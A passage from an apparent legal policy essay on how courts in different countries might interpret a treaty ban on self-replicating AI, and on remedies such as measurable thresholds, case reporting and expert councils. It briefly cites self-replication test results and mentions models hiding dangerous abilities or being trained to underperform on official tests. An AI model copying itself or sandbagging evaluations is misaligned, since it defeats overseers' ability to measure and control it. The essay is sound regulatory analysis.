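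Criminal courts resolve serious doubts in the defendant's favor, so they would lean toward the readings of courts B and C. If every country made violating the ban a crime, this tendency could lead their courts to agree on a narrow reading. The readings are more likely to diverge if country A leaves the ban to a regulator and country C sends offenders to prison.

Criminal courts can face pressure to read a treaty-based statute narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), six U.S. Supreme Court justices refused to apply the chemical weapons statute to a private quarrel, even though the statute's definition closely followed the treaty's. A judge in country C might likewise find it hard to believe that the legislature meant to imprison people over four successes in a laboratory.

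The three courts might be applying statutes with different wording. One legislature could ban systems "able to" copy themselves, and another could ban systems that "pose a serious risk" of doing so. Courts A and B would then both be right about their own statutes. The "inconsistency" wording in Australia's sales statutes may have had a similar effect. However, different statutes do not always lead to different readings, as the German ruling on foreign officials shows.

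AI also changes faster than courts decide cases. In the tests by Air and colleagues, the success rate for one leading developer's models rose from 0 to 33 percent in under a year, and the rate for another's rose from 6 to 81 percent. Court B's ruling on a model with a 4 percent success rate could be out of date before an appeal court heard the case, and the developer might keep citing it to defend later models.

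Progress in AI could also hide the courts' disagreement. The best models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in the summer of 2025. If the next model copied itself in 81 of 100 trials, courts A and B would both ban it without having agreed on what "capable" means. Court C would still wait for a copy in use, and it could cite AISI's caveat that the tasks are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world.

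### Which reading a developer would follow

A developer could make the disagreement irrelevant by following the strictest reading everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report two views on whether AI companies will do this. One is that a company can offer the same model in every market and change only the accompanying documents, so strict rules would have only local effect. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and building a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the companies that have signed the code would follow it worldwide.

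The invented ban concerns the model itself, so whether court A's reading affects other countries depends on what the developer's options cost. Suppose retraining the model so that it can no longer copy itself would cost the developer $40 million, making a separate version for country A would cost $15 million, and leaving country A would cost $100 million in lost profit. The developer would make the separate version, and court A's reading would have no effect elsewhere. If the separate version cost $60 million instead, the developer would retrain the model for everyone, and people in countries B and C would get a protection their courts had not required.

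A separate version would suit the developer better than it would suit country A, because the unchanged model in country B could still copy itself onto a computer in country A. Country A's regulator would have a strong reason to demand the change everywhere, but no power to require it abroad.

Alternatively, the developer could seek out the most lenient court. It could bring a test case in country C first and cite the victory in the other two countries, or settle wherever it expected to lose, so that most of the published rulings favored it. This is speculation, although the large share of bribery cases that end in settlements shows how easily a disputed point can go without a ruling. The developer could also combine the strict and lenient strategies by retraining its model to protect its reputation while arguing in court that the law did not require the change.

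### Writing the answer into the treaty and the statutes

States could give a central court final authority to interpret the treaty, or let the parties adopt binding interpretations. If they accept neither, the most direct remedy is to define the red line with a measurable threshold. For example, the treaty could ban any system that copies itself in more than 1 percent of 1,000 attempts on a specified test. A model with a true success rate of 4 percent would almost certainly exceed that threshold, so courts A, B and C would have little room to disagree about whether it is banned.

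The evidence that thresholds lead national courts to the same reading is indirect. Under the Sales Convention, a judge has far less to decide about the two-year outer limit for reporting defects than about whether the buyer reported them within a "reasonable time". AI law offers almost no experience with thresholds, since none of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues mapped sets a capability threshold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a technical workshop paper, describes the thresholds in existing proposals and commitments as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

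A numerical threshold is also only as clear as the rule for calculating the rate. In Air and colleagues' tests, one model refused the task in 77 of 124 runs, attempted it in the other 47, and succeeded in nine. Its success rate was 19 percent of attempts but 7 percent of all runs. Under a 10 percent threshold, the model would break the ban if refusals were excluded but comply if they were counted.

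A threshold's main drawback is that it can miss the danger it was meant to capture. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, some of whom discussed red lines for AI that does AI research. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the real risk. Another expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" later. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the official test. AISI reports that models can hide dangerous abilities when told to, though it had not caught one doing so unprompted during its tests.

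The parties would therefore have to revise the test often, and each revision would have to become law in every country. So a threshold solves the problem of interpretation partly by replacing it with the problem of keeping national laws up to date. If one legislature took three years to adopt a new version, that country's courts would apply the old number while others applied the new one.

A uniform interpretation clause has almost no downside and would make it harder for court B or C to ignore court A. The evidence for its effect is weak, given the contrast between arbitration and sales law in Australia. The drafters of an AI treaty could strengthen the clause by requiring courts to give reasons whenever they depart from a foreign ruling. Anyone could then check whether a court had complied, which is nearly impossible under Article 7. This requirement would make judgments longer and meet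 some resistance in countries such as Denmark, where judges traditionally give brief reasons.

If every country enacted the red line in identical words, two national courts could no longer reach different results by each correctly reading a different text. The best evidence that shared wording helps courts converge comes from arbitration, where Australian judges rely most on decisions from three places that share their Model Law. Those places are also nearby common-law systems, however, which may explain some of that reliance. Every statute should also state that the treaty's definition replaces any domestic one. New Zealand's treatment of the Sales Convention as a complete code is a model for this.

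Identical wording would be politically difficult, because legislatures would have to accept a text they could not amend and fit it into very different criminal codes. It would also not be enough to make national courts' readings converge, as the narrow reading in *Bond* shows.

### Making sure that courts see one another's rulings

The treaty could require each state to report every ruling on the ban. CLOUT, UNCITRAL's case-law database, has no such requirement behind it. It depends on unpaid correspondents, and some rulings reach it many years late. An AI treaty would produce few cases, so governments could send in the full text of each one, along with regulators' decisions and settlements. Reporting settlements would also make it less useful for a developer to settle the cases it expects to lose, as long as each settlement had to state the facts and the reading of the ban that the regulator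 relied on.

A reporting duty needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on a different kind of report, those on serious AI incidents. Ten of their 20 jurisdictions had no such duty of their own, and only three provisions in the sample stated both a deadline and a penalty for missing it. An AI treaty could, for example, set a 60-day deadline and require a public list of the states that missed it. The main problem would be confidentiality, because governments would insist on removing security information and some would remove too much.

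A public digest would save judges from reading every ruling. Justice French used UNCITRAL's digest to find foreign cases in the Australian truck case, so at least one digest has influenced a judgment. UNCITRAL's digest does not choose between conflicting readings, however, and a similar one for the AI treaty would list the readings of courts A, B and C side by side. It could still help by recording the test results in each case and whether the court had needed its reading to decide the case, which summaries often leave out. Such a note might have stopped the Louisiana court from treating the German court's "maybe" about safety rules as a holding.

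A digest of a few dozen rulings would need only a small staff, but someone would have to pay them every year, and UNCITRAL could not even afford to keep its case-law database.

Lawyers also have to know that such sources exist. Hayward describes how Justice Kaplan dealt with this in Hong Kong in the early 1990s, when arbitration law there was new. Kaplan added a note to one judgment recommending two books on the Model Law. In another judgment, Kaplan told lawyers that anyone arguing a point on the New York Convention "must start with" a leading textbook and a yearbook of foreign decisions, neither of which the lawyers in the case had cited. Such a note takes a judge a few minutes to write, but Kaplan was already an arbitration expert, and few judges know the AI literature well enough to recommend any of it.

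### Bringing outside advice to the judge

A standing expert council, unlike a neutral digest, could state that court C's reading does not fit the text. The council would need engineers as well as lawyers, because the dispute between courts A and B is partly about what a 4 percent success rate means. It could assess the technical studies as Uuk and colleagues did. Three of them separately rated each study against a fixed list of questions and settled disagreements by majority vote. They concede that such ratings are partly subjective.

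The CISG Advisory Council's record suggests that courts will use an opinion when it fits their existing practice. Dutch courts often cite the council's opinion on standard terms, but German and Austrian courts have kept the notice periods the council criticized. Courts have treated UNHCR's guidelines on social groups similarly. An AI council would also struggle to be independent, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work or have worked for the companies that build them. Paying enough independent experts would be the largest expense.

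The treaty's secretariat could also make submissions in individual cases, which a judge would have to deal with even if they would never look up an opinion. UNHCR does this in refugee cases, and in 2023 the UK Supreme Court relied heavily on its evidence when it stopped the government from sending asylum seekers to Rwanda. That evidence mostly concerned how Rwanda treated refugees, so the case supports making submissions about facts more than submissions about what a treaty means.

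Official readings can be influential without being binding. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* treats the European Commission's guidelines, together with the EU's code of practice, as the most authoritative reading of the act's duties on advanced models until a court rules. But companies have to take the Commission's view seriously simply because it enforces the act. A treaty secretariat with no enforcement power would depend on persuasion. It would also answer to the member governments, so if courts A and B disagreed, it might say nothing rather than tell a member that its court was wrong.

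Hayward's proposal avoids that difficulty because the invitation comes from the court. It is based on *Hypertec*, a Canadian arbitration case from 2023 in which the judge asked a foreign law firm for help even though one party objected. The firm provided ten pages of written submissions for free. The judge explained that a court sometimes lacks the means to do national and international research itself, and said the help benefited the parties and the development of the law. Hayward suggests that Australian judges in Sales Convention cases could seek similar help from a foreign law firm, an academic or UNCITRAL's national committee in Australia.

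Court B could use the same procedure to ask a specialist how courts elsewhere had read "capable", and an engineer what the four copies showed. That would help most when neither side has mentioned court A's ruling. Courts could do this now, without a new institution. But Hayward admits that such appointments are fairly rare in Australia and that the idea needs a motivated judge. The judge in *Hypertec* had a background in arbitration. A court would also have to find an adviser without ties to the developer or its rivals, and free help may be hard to get in a case that depends on secret test results.

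A judges' network like the one for child abduction would give national courts some motivation to read an AI red line the same way, although nobody can separate the existing network's effect from that of reciprocity between governments. A network requires little beyond travel and time, but its members must avoid discussing how to decide a pending case, because the parties would not hear the discussion and could not respond to it.

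The judges in the abduction network also have thousands of cases a year to discuss. A judge who joined an AI network might never hear a red-line case, and any case that did arise might go to a judge outside the network. A country could solve this by sending all red-line cases to one court. But if that court adopted a poor reading, no other trial court in the country would have a case in which to disagree.
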